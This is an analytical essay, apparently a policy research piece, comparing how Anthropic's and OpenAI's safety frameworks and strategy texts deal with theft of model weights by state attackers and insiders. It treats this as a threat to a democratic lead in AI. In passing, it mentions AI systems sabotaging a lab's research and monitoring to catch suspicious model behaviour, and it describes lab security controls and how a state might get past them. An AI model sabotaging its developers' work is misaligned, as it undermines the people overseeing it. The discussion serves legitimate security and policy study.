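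The six-week delay seems to have weakened Anthropic's position only slightly. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but research continued during that time. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Critics of the slowdown can fairly call that trivial, but it is good news for security because it suggests that a lab can make time for security work without giving up much of its lead.

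A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The announcement doesn't rule that out. The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real, because companies can face legal liability for misleading investors. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to settle the question. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, suggested that the timing made sense because Chinese companies have more to gain from stealing the weights as American labs make distillation harder. That is a guess about motives, but the incentive is real, and it would grow as labs closed off other ways to get their models' capabilities.

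### How the strategy texts answer the questions

Anthropic's strategy depends on a lead over China. Amodei's main geopolitical reason for not stopping AI development is that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. An equally good model in Chinese hands would defeat the purpose of the lead. Amodei also prefers Anthropic to be ahead of other American companies, because its example then carries more weight. The strategy doesn't depend on this second lead, since he writes that setting an example still works "to some extent" from behind.

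The most useful statement about current security is the admission that in November 2026 Anthropic's protection fell short of what it wanted for its next model, though the admission doesn't specify a class of attacker. The 2025 remark about espionage names China but concerns the industry's research secrets. A reader can't tell from either statement whether China could take Anthropic's weights today.

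None of this material sets a target date for stopping state attackers. The closest is January 2027, when Anthropic hopes to resume training, but the company hasn't tied that date to a level of protection against any particular attacker.

The 2025 recommendations place the admissions best, listing lab security and export controls side by side as national priorities. The June 2026 essay puts them four sections apart. The clearest sentence about state attackers is in the framework, which lawyers and legislative staff will read more closely than anyone else. Amodei could fix most of this with one sentence in the next essay on export controls, saying that the lead also depends on keeping the weights away from Chinese intelligence and, if true, that Anthropic can't yet promise to do so.

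Anthropic's framework only partly addresses what happens if a theft succeeds. A lab would have to report the theft to the government within 15 days of discovering it, but the incident rules don't cover what the government should do next. If American labs were partway through a waiting period when they learned that China had the same model, the government would face the harder decision of whether to hold them to the waiting period or let them race.

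## The state attackers Anthropic's security standard leaves out

Amodei's essays and Anthropic's proposals to the government don't specify which attackers the company can stop. Anthropic answers that question in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in the Risk Reports it has published under that policy since February 2026. It has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, and over that time it has scaled back its promises about state attackers while admitting more about the limits of its defenses against them.

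### The 2023 promise

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models and protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic promised that, before it trained such a model, its security would make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the model and states unable to steal it without significant expense. An appendix described the commitment on states more modestly, as "some defense against state-level attackers".

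A promise to make theft expensive is weak against states, given what they can spend, but it did cover them. Anthropic left stronger protection to ASL-4, which it offered only as an early guess. At that level, theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if many employees and the model itself helped the thief. Possible measures included rooms built to intelligence-agency standards, software protection fit for top secret material, and confidential computing. Anthropic expected this to take new research and "multiple years of advance planning".

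Anthropic also guessed which capabilities would call for ASL-4. One was AI research, where a model's weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Aschenbrenner worries about nearly the same danger, that a rival will use a stolen model to build better ones. So Anthropic had considered this danger in 2023 and matched it with protection against states.

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training whenever its models outgrew its protections, and to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped the second commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025, because it thought dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups and the rule added needless complexity. When ASL-3 came into force two months later, ASL-4, the level meant to protect against state attackers, was still mostly undefined.

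An emergency exception allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions after consulting governments, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic did not discuss what would happen if the same state was also stealing from it. In that case, moving faster might only give the state better models to steal.

### Which states the standard covers

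Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, replaced detailed lists of security measures with a general standard and listed which attackers were in and out of scope. The changelogs record only one later change to the list of attackers. The full list appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

The ASL-3 Security Standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and some employees. It also covers state-sponsored programs that use broad techniques not aimed at Anthropic. It leaves out state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company, for instance with new attack chains or through a compromised insider. It also leaves out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop attacks using zero-days.

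Anthropic's security standard covers a foreign intelligence service that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not one that specifically sets out to steal Claude. A plan that depends on keeping a lead has to worry mainly about targeted attacks like the latter, which on RAND's scale means the two highest classes of attacker. Anthropic called the new list a clarification, but it removed the standard's already weak promise about targeted state attacks.

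Anthropic left state attackers out of its ASL-3 security standard on the grounds that further tests should confirm that an ASL-3 model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This makes sense for weapons, because the first weapons threshold concerns models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree, and a state weapons program already employs much better scientists. Anthropic had a higher threshold for models that would help state programs, and it expected those models to need ASL-4.

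The reason for leaving states out is less convincing for hacking. In version 2.2, Anthropic lists cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but sets no threshold and requires no particular security. None of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version concerns cyberattacks either. Yet by June 2026 Amodei thought Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had made AI models strategically important to nations. If he was right, a state that stole such a model would gain some ability to do harm, and the original reason no longer holds for models like that.

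The standard's scope mattered because Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it couldn't show that it met the standard, and as a last resort it would delete the weights. To meet the standard, it had to model the threats, commission independent tests by expert hackers and show that the protections also held in partners' data centers. It expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees on security and related work. None of these requirements depended on whether a state that targeted the company could succeed.

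### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated the standard with Claude Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Anthropic described the change on its website as "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

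The term "sophisticated" insider is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. Anthropic applies it to anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A "basic" insider, who remains in scope, has neither and would first have to break in. On May 14, the policy began explicitly excluding an engineer who works with the weights every day and decides to sell them, even with no state involved.

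The change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it. The timing doesn't prove that the release of Claude Opus 4 was the motive, because a company about to certify itself against a standard reads the wording closely and may well find that it covers more than anyone intended. The changelog doesn't show whether Anthropic could have met the older wording.

Late changes have a drawback even when the reasons are good. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) makes this complaint about changes to Anthropic's capability thresholds. The original idea was that the company would commit in advance to what it would do if a given event happened. Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes relax its rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so in response to an imminent event. The same argument applies to security, because if a company can change which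 attackers a standard covers a week before it takes effect, outsiders can rely less on the standards it has promised for later.

### Why Anthropic thought theft mattered less

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog, one for each of the two capabilities that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. Anthropic added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. For the other capability, automating the work of a junior AI researcher, the danger was that AI systems inside the company would sabotage its work, which doesn't require theft.

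The argument about weapons is reasonable on likelihood but leaves out severity. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but it can't recall weights that someone has posted online. The number of employees is also a poor measure, since it takes only one to steal the weights. If only a few people can take the weights, those people are easier to watch, which is a reason to keep them in scope.

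Neither reason concerns a rival who just uses the model, which is a bigger problem for a plan that depends on keeping a lead. A Chinese lab that stole an automated junior researcher could run as many copies as its chips allowed to help develop its next model. That would shrink Anthropic's lead even though the lab would not be building a biological weapon and the AI would not be sabotaging anyone.

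Anthropic recognized this danger but planned to deal with it only at a late stage. Version 2.2 sets a higher threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, which it defines as making two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in one year. Models that reached this threshold required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which is meant to protect against theft by states, and Anthropic expected that they might need stronger security. A rival could benefit greatly from a model well short of that threshold.

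In Anthropic's defense, the policy is meant to prevent catastrophes, and a company has no obligation to use its safety framework to protect a lead. But something else must then protect the lead, and the strategy texts don't provide for that.

### From unnecessary to out of reach

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the two Risk Reports, excludes three groups from the scope of ASL-3: state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. It adds a new explanation to what was by then a familiar list. Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with abilities such as novel zero-day attacks "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

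In 2025 Anthropic argued that it didn't need to stop these attackers, which left open whether it could. The February sentence shows that it could not, because it describes what Anthropic had achieved against them by a particular date. This is the kind of statement the third of the six questions asks for, and Anthropic made it without a press report forcing it to.

Anthropic promises only that most non-state attackers would fail, but several of the ten notable controls it lists would also hinder a state's spies. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights. Limits on outgoing data make copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice. Employees' devices run only approved software, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Even someone with stolen credentials can't perform sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.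 A state would have to get past all of these controls, perhaps by recruiting two people or by finding a flaw in the software that enforces them.

The list of models in the same report shows another weakness. Anthropic offers national security customers a version called Claude Gov, which runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds and requires a security clearance to use. In February, the most capable Claude Gov was a modified Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic presumed that the two had similar abilities. Sonnet 4.5 was also sold through the ordinary commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a foreign state that wanted those abilities could attack a commercial copy instead of the classified one.

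### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with novel zero-day chains were still out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier AI developer, itself included, currently met the bar for stopping them.

Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defenses, and the claim is convenient because it makes the company's own shortfall look normal. Still, it is plausible, since RAND thought in 2024 that even SL4 would be a considerable burden. It is also a problem for Anthropic's strategy. If several American labs have similar models and none can keep a state out, the democratic lead is only as safe as the least protected lab. China could catch up by stealing a competitor's weights even if Anthropic's own were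 perfectly secure.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. New computing power comes from more providers, some with less mature security. AI models improve faster than defenses, so motivated attackers become more sophisticated than a lab can reliably stop. And as labs verify customers more strictly and block distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

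Anthropic partly controls the first trend. It could restrict its best weights to its most secure data centers, but it would then have less computing power for them. The description of the second trend may be too pessimistic, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, although they have to fix the flaws before an attacker uses them. A commenter later suggested that the third, an incentive, might explain the timing of the six-week training delay. Anthropic had publicly described this incentive three months before the delay, so the commenter's guess was at least consistent with the company's thinking.

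The public version omits caveats on six of the ten security controls, and ai.rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six. The omission seems reasonable, because an attacker could use those details. Someone judging a strategy mostly needs to know which attackers the controls are meant to stop, and Anthropic published that.

The gap became more pressing when the report disclosed an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used Model 2 and Claude Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release.

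In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to find the root causes of problems that its staff had solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could already handle reliably. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. So Model 2 was already useful for building its successors, though it was not an automated researcher, and a rival trying to catch up would want to steal it. Mowshowitz writes that the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad" and objects that Anthropic still protected it only to ASL-3.

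### A requirement becomes a recommendation

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The old policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest of four small revisions since then, that it gave this up because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Version 2.2 already had a footnote saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, but version 3.0 built the whole policy around that possibility.

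This is why the new policy has separate columns for the company's plans and its recommendations to the industry. The two differ most for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold for that category if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. At double the pace, two years' progress fits into one, so if effective computing power normally grew by a factor of nine in a year, it would grow by a factor of 81.

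At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that theft would not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backed the thief. The recommendation of roughly SL4 follows from this. The argument should also cover malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. So Anthropic thinks the industry should eventually stop most of the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out.

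Anthropic's own plan is only to "resource and complete" the moonshot security projects, so Anthropic could fulfill it even if none of the ideas worked.

| Version | ASL-3 and state attackers | Security for models that greatly accelerate AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | States should not be able to steal weights without significant expense | Early guess: theft prohibitively costly for states |
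| 2.2 (May 2025) | Only untargeted state attacks in scope | Requirement: at least ASL-4, to protect against theft by states |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Targeted state attacks still out of scope | Recommendation to the industry: roughly SL4. Company plan: security research projects |

Even the recommendation may be too low. A model that could replace a leading lab's entire research staff would surely be a top-priority target for states, which calls for SL5 on RAND's scale. Anthropic says that developers should calibrate security to the strongest plausible attackers, which could justify going beyond SL4. But it has dropped the expectation, stated in version 2.2, that a higher standard might be necessary.

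The argument against acting alone is also weaker for security than for other safety measures. A lab that refuses dangerous requests may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a lab that keeps its weights safe also protects its own investment. A state that can't steal Anthropic's model may still steal a similar one from another lab, so one company's expensive defenses would do only a little for the national lead. That is a good argument for government standards, but a poor one for leaving Anthropic's best model exposed when it is ahead of everyone else's.

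The threshold has also moved. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the criterion of doubling the pace of progress if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. The company wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace suggests that it hasn't begun, but this is the wrong test for theft. If research problems kept getting harder and AI tools only just made up for it, progress would look normal, but a rival without those tools would be falling behind and could catch up by stealing them. The weights would therefore be extremely valuable to a state before Anthropic's SL4 recommendation applied to them.

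One reason to prefer the new approach, which GovAI recounts, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The Risk Reports fit that explanation, because Anthropic has been more open about its weaknesses since it stopped having to fix them at a set point.

### When Anthropic is ahead

The recommendation does bind the company in one scenario, which Anthropic calls "Anthropic in the lead" in an appendix on competitors. The scenario applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was under control, along the lines of its recommendations to the industry. It would delay development and deployment as needed until it had that argument or no longer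 believed it had a significant lead.

This is a serious commitment, because it would apply when Anthropic was most tempted not to wait. It is also the closest that version 3.4 comes to requiring protection against states. But it works only if the lead lasts long enough for Anthropic to build that protection, and until then a state could steal the model. Building the protection could take about 12 months, judging by Dean's estimate for moving from level 3 to level 5.

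If Anthropic noticed that its model had been stolen, it might conclude that it no longer had a significant lead, which would end its duty to delay. A foreign intelligence service could in effect cancel the company's safety pause this way. If Anthropic didn't notice the theft, it would keep waiting while the thief used the model. The condition refers only to a competitor that will "develop" such a model, not one that might steal it. A better version would require Anthropic to check for signs of theft throughout the delay and to say in advance what it would do if it found them.

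A second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have catastrophic risk under control. Anthropic would then match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own models until it could. This might improve its security if the competitors' measures included good security. By August, though, Anthropic believed none of them could stop a capable state, so matching them would not have closed the gap.

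The policy also makes an exception for rivals that agree to common rules. Developers would need to protect their weights against the strongest attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", so those inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because a thief who follows the same safety rules is much less dangerous than one who follows none.

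The clause is hard to reconcile with a strategy of staying ahead, however. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. If Chinese developers joined a credible safety regime, the policy would no longer require protecting American weights from them, even though American chip policy would still treat them as rivals. The safety rules might make a stolen model less dangerous, but they would not restore the lead. Anthropic could resolve this by saying that the clause applies only to catastrophic risk and that the company would still protect its weights from every competitor.

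### The roadmap

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse and public policy. The company publishes a redacted copy and must discuss any missed goals in its Risk Reports. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it, and hopes public goals will push its teams to make sacrifices they would otherwise put off.

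Anthropic announced the launch of the moonshot projects in April 2026 and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects. This came about two and a half years after it first wrote that stopping state attackers would take new research and several years of planning. Some preparation surely happened in between, but the timing suggests that the most ambitious part of the work started late.

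In the August Risk Report, as thezvi quotes it, Anthropic plans to complete the moonshot projects and three other measures "by the time models reach this threshold", meaning the one for automated AI research. In principle this deadline is better than a fixed date, because the work would be ready when the danger arrived. In practice Anthropic decides when a model has reached the threshold, and it revised the definition in both April and July 2026. Models could also reach the threshold before the security research is finished.

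Another of the measures, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything," might help sooner. Anthropic would keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or models. This would be directly relevant to the insiders that ASL-3 leaves out, and it would make the company more likely to notice a theft.

thezvi reports only marginal progress toward the four measures, and thinks that they would be inadequate even if Anthropic completed them all. Good security would prevent theft, Mowshowitz argues, but would do nothing about loss of control or the concentration of power. That is right as a criticism of the whole safety plan. For the narrower purpose of protecting a lead, security is the part that matters most.

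### How the policy and Risk Reports answer the questions

The policy depends less on a lead than Amodei's strategy does. Most of it would still make sense if Anthropic were second or third, though the commitment to delay lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. But Anthropic's analysis of the risks increasingly resembles its strategy. In February, Anthropic warned that automated research could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". In August, in a passage that thezvi reproduces, it gave the example of an authoritarian regime building a self-reinforcing lead in AI.

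Anthropic does very well on the next two questions. Its list of attackers in and out of scope makes clear that a state specifically targeting the company is out of scope. It also dates its admission that it can't yet defend against such states, and it repeated that admission six months later. It does poorly on setting a target date for stopping them, because neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 includes one.

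The admissions are hard to find. In February they were in an appendix, on pages 100 and 101 of a 104-page document. The executive summary mentions only "controls to prevent theft of model weights", without saying which thieves the controls are meant to stop. For the risk that automated research could upset the balance of power, it lists monitoring of the models' research abilities and checks for dangerous goals, but no protection against theft. Anthropic thought its best model was still far from that capability, so the omission mattered little then. In August the equivalent passage was again in an appendix, in a 186-page report. One sentence in the summary would have been enough to inform readers who never reach the appendix.

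Anthropic has become less specific about what it would do after a theft. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to develop procedures for "responding to a security incident involving model weights" and test them with exercises. It also tested models for dangerous capabilities without their safety training, partly because a thief could remove that training, and left a margin in case someone stole a model and improved it. Version 3.4 has no equivalent commitment to plan and rehearse for a theft, though the procedures may well still exist. Neither version says whether the company would slow down, speed up or change nothing if a rival state had its best model.

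## OpenAI's coalition strategy and its security commitments

OpenAI has been more candid about security in public arguments for its strategy than in its safety frameworks. This is nearly the reverse of Anthropic, which is most candid about state attackers in its appendices and least candid in its strategy essays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a newspaper in 2024 that keeping the lead would require protecting model weights from theft. But OpenAI's safety frameworks do not make clear whether its own protections are meant to stop a state.

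### Security as the first condition

Altman's article, "Who will control the future of AI?", came out in the Washington Post on July 25, 2024. Axios (2024) interviewed Altman the day before and published long extracts. He called for a US-led global coalition to make sure a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. If authoritarian governments took the lead, he wrote, they would force companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and perhaps build a new generation of cyberweapons. The plan depends on a lead, because a government with an equally good model could do most of these things.

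Altman named four things the United States had to get right: security first, then infrastructure, commercial diplomacy (including export controls) and global governance. He wanted American companies to develop better cyberdefenses and data center security, so that hackers couldn't steal model weights or training data. *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, a page of quotations from the article, gives the purpose in Altman's words: "to ensure that our coalition maintains the lead in current and future models".

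The article, published in a national newspaper, made security against theft its first condition and tied it directly to the lead. The point could hardly have been placed more prominently. Three months later, Amodei proposed a similar coalition without mentioning the need to guard the models.

Altman also implied that the work was unfinished, since he wrote that companies still needed to develop these defenses. But "hackers" could mean anyone from a teenager to a foreign intelligence service, and the only deadline in the extracts is "as quickly as possible". He was describing what the whole industry needed, so readers wouldn't learn how well OpenAI protected its own weights.

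### Theft moves down the list

In March 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) warned that America's lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing", citing the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The proposals had five parts: relief from state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. OpenAI's submission had no separate heading for lab security, unlike Anthropic's that month.

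Lehane discusses weight theft in the section on export controls. He wants the government to help American AI systems win customers in allied countries while protecting them from intellectual property theft "by the PRC and other malign actors", and he gives stolen model weights as one example. His wording is more specific than Altman's "hackers" because it names China, but it concerns systems abroad more than the research clusters where OpenAI trains its best models. Lehane also asks for classified intelligence about state threats, including Chinese economic espionage.

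The strongest warning in the submission is about copyright. Lehane writes that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like and American companies can't rely on fair use. He gives no comparable warning about theft of model weights, although a rival who copied them would benefit from all that data without collecting it.

Lehane also asks the government to protect participating companies from state rules that "focus on frontier model security", and gives California's SB 1047 as an example. One federal standard might well be better than many state ones, but the federal scheme he proposes is voluntary, and the security requirements he suggests are for data centers in partner countries.

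### More data centers to protect

Two months later, in May, OpenAI began turning the coalition into a business by announcing OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). Through the program, the company helps governments build data centers and offers their citizens a customized ChatGPT. In return, those countries invest in Stargate, OpenAI's large data center project. OpenAI wanted ten partnerships in the first phase. In a note on the program's security, OpenAI put extending and maintaining its technology leadership first among three guiding principles.

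The program could strengthen the coalition while making OpenAI's models easier to steal, because every new site adds staff, suppliers and a building that an intruder could enter. A host government might also want its own copy of the models.

OpenAI partly addresses this problem. Nobody can access its models without its direct approval, and it reviews each new model before deployment because some may be too risky for certain locations. If OpenAI used that review to keep its best model out of less secure sites, thieves abroad could steal only an older model, and much of the lead could survive. In the note, OpenAI also promises "state-of-the-art protections" that scale with the models' capabilities, but it doesn't specify which attackers they should stop.

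### A lead in computing power

By 2026 OpenAI was describing the lead somewhat differently. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its June blueprint for federal law, the company asks the government to strengthen export controls and protect America's advantage in computing power, and calls leadership in computing "a frontier safety strategy" as well as an economic and military priority.

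A lead in computing power is much harder to steal than a lead in models, because copying a model's files doesn't give the thief any chips. This version of OpenAI's strategy is therefore less exposed to theft than the 2024 version. It is still exposed because OpenAI also wants democratic governments to decide how fast AI should advance, and if they chose to slow down, a stolen model would stay up to date for longer.

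The blueprint covers weight security in one sentence, which would require companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. OpenAI doesn't specify how strong the protection should be. Companies would also report "unauthorized access to sensitive model weights", but OpenAI lists this among incidents "involving deployed models". On a literal reading, companies would have to protect the weights of unreleased models but report thefts only of released ones. This is probably careless drafting, but it matters because rivals often want the unreleased model most. Anthropic's framework of the same month covers the theft of any model above its thresholds and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting it, while OpenAI proposes no deadline.

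A better idea in the blueprint is to have independent experts periodically assess the leading developers and report to CAISI, the US government's AI center. Model security would be among the first subjects they cover. The government could then learn how well each lab protects its weights, even if the findings are never made public.

Altman returned to the idea of a coalition in July, when he proposed a US-led forum that would give AI technology to countries and companies that took part and followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Like Amodei's bargain with adversaries, this offer would lose much of its appeal to a government that had already stolen the best model.

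In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) conceded that powerful capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories". He expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. On this view, a lead gives defenders a limited time to repair important systems before everyone has strong hacking tools, which is a more modest aim than permanent superiority. Lehane doesn't discuss theft, which could shorten that time without warning, and he asks for stronger cybersecurity protections only in general terms.

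OpenAI's sequel to the June blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, argues that governments should require AI developers, among others, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI promises separate proposals on pacing AI development soon. Those would be a natural place to explain what should happen if a rival steals a model during a slowdown.

### What OpenAI wrote about weights in 2024

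OpenAI's most informative account of weight security, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024), is older than any of these strategy texts. It says that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" pursue AI and that OpenAI defends against them every day. The phrase almost certainly includes states, though OpenAI avoids the word.

OpenAI gives much the same reason as RAND for why weights are hard to protect, which is that they have to stay online to be useful. The company proposes six kinds of improvement:

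- hardware that keeps weights encrypted until they reach the AI chip
- stronger isolation of networks and of customers who share a data center
- tighter physical security, possibly including remote switches that wipe data after a break-in
- audits designed for AI systems
- AI tools for defenders
- overlapping safeguards, with continuing research into how to defeat them

OpenAI says these measures will take research and investment at the scale it needs. It calls encrypted computing on AI chips a young technology whose success is "far from given". So in May 2024 OpenAI lacked, or had only early versions of, several protections that it thought advanced AI would need. A careful reader could conclude that a capable state could probably steal its weights, though OpenAI didn't draw that conclusion itself. RAND drew a similar one about online models in general that year.

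OpenAI's later updates are less revealing. OpenAI (2025) reported in February that it had made "significant investments" in protecting its research systems, including unreleased weights, and called itself a leader in AI security. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), published in March, OpenAI said it expected its adversaries to become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent". It had hired the security company SpecterOps to attack its systems, and raised its largest reward for reporting a serious flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. These are good practices, but OpenAI didn't report what SpecterOps managed to reach, so outsiders can't tell how well these efforts are working.

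### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main safety framework is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) published the first version in December 2023 to track and protect against catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels and kept two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of capability.

| Capability | High | Critical |
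|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
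| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Can fully automate AI research |
| Security required | The High standard, described in an appendix | Not yet specified; OpenAI must halt further development until it is |

The High standard requires OpenAI to model threats, use several layers of defense, limit and log access, check suppliers, watch for intrusions around the clock and hire outside auditors. OpenAI says its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", which covers everyone and doesn't specify how strong an attacker it expects to stop. The appendix doesn't name states as attackers. Elsewhere, the framework describes the biological risk at the High level as terrorism by non-state groups, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't thinking mainly about what a state could do with a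 stolen model.

In its High standard, OpenAI says its practices align with ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP. A company can satisfy these general information security standards and approval schemes without showing that it could withstand a top-priority operation by a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI doesn't use the RAND levels. A month earlier, Lehane had complained that FedRAMP, the government's approval process for cloud services, took 12 to 18 months with "no clear evidence of additional protection for government data". Following FedRAMP's controls is different from waiting for its approval, but OpenAI evidently didn't regard the approval as strong proof of security.

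OpenAI's wording for Critical models is stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI must stop developing such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and the model needs those safeguards during development even if OpenAI never releases it. OpenAI also says its approach will have to be robust to malicious actors inside and outside the company. This could become a standard for protecting models from theft by states. But OpenAI writes the standard itself, and its leadership makes the final decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

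OpenAI also sets a high threshold for AI research capabilities that would require more than its High security standard. Crossing it takes either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace, so a model that tripled it could cross Anthropic's threshold and still need only High security at OpenAI. A rival that stole such a model could use it to catch up long before OpenAI had to write a stricter standard.

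ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found version 2 better organized than the first but thought it impossible to judge OpenAI's security from principles like these. The blog wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to resist and those it didn't, as Anthropic does. It also suggested publishing the results of attempted break-ins, which would be even more useful. An attacker list is a statement of intent, whereas "a skilled team spent three months trying to copy the weights and failed" is evidence.

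### A framework for regulators

In 2026 OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its short security section is more concrete about model weights than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, screens employees and contractors, and by default restricts outgoing connections from the places where models run.

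Like Anthropic's controls, these measures would make espionage harder. But OpenAI again specifies neither a class of attacker nor a RAND security level. It promises "appropriate" measures to protect its critical assets from unauthorized access, but outsiders can't tell which measures would fall short of that standard.

OpenAI describes the public version as a summary of the safety and security framework it maintains under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The summary may therefore omit the most useful part, a more specific paragraph about attackers. If the full version has one, OpenAI could publish that paragraph without revealing how its defenses work.

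### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply the unfinished part of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. It announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company was tightening its controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

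On August 7, some of the places where OpenAI used Astra did not meet the company's own new security requirements. This is the closest OpenAI has come to a dated admission about its security, and it is similar to Anthropic's admission in November that its security fell short of what it wanted for its next model. Neither company said which attackers it was worried about.

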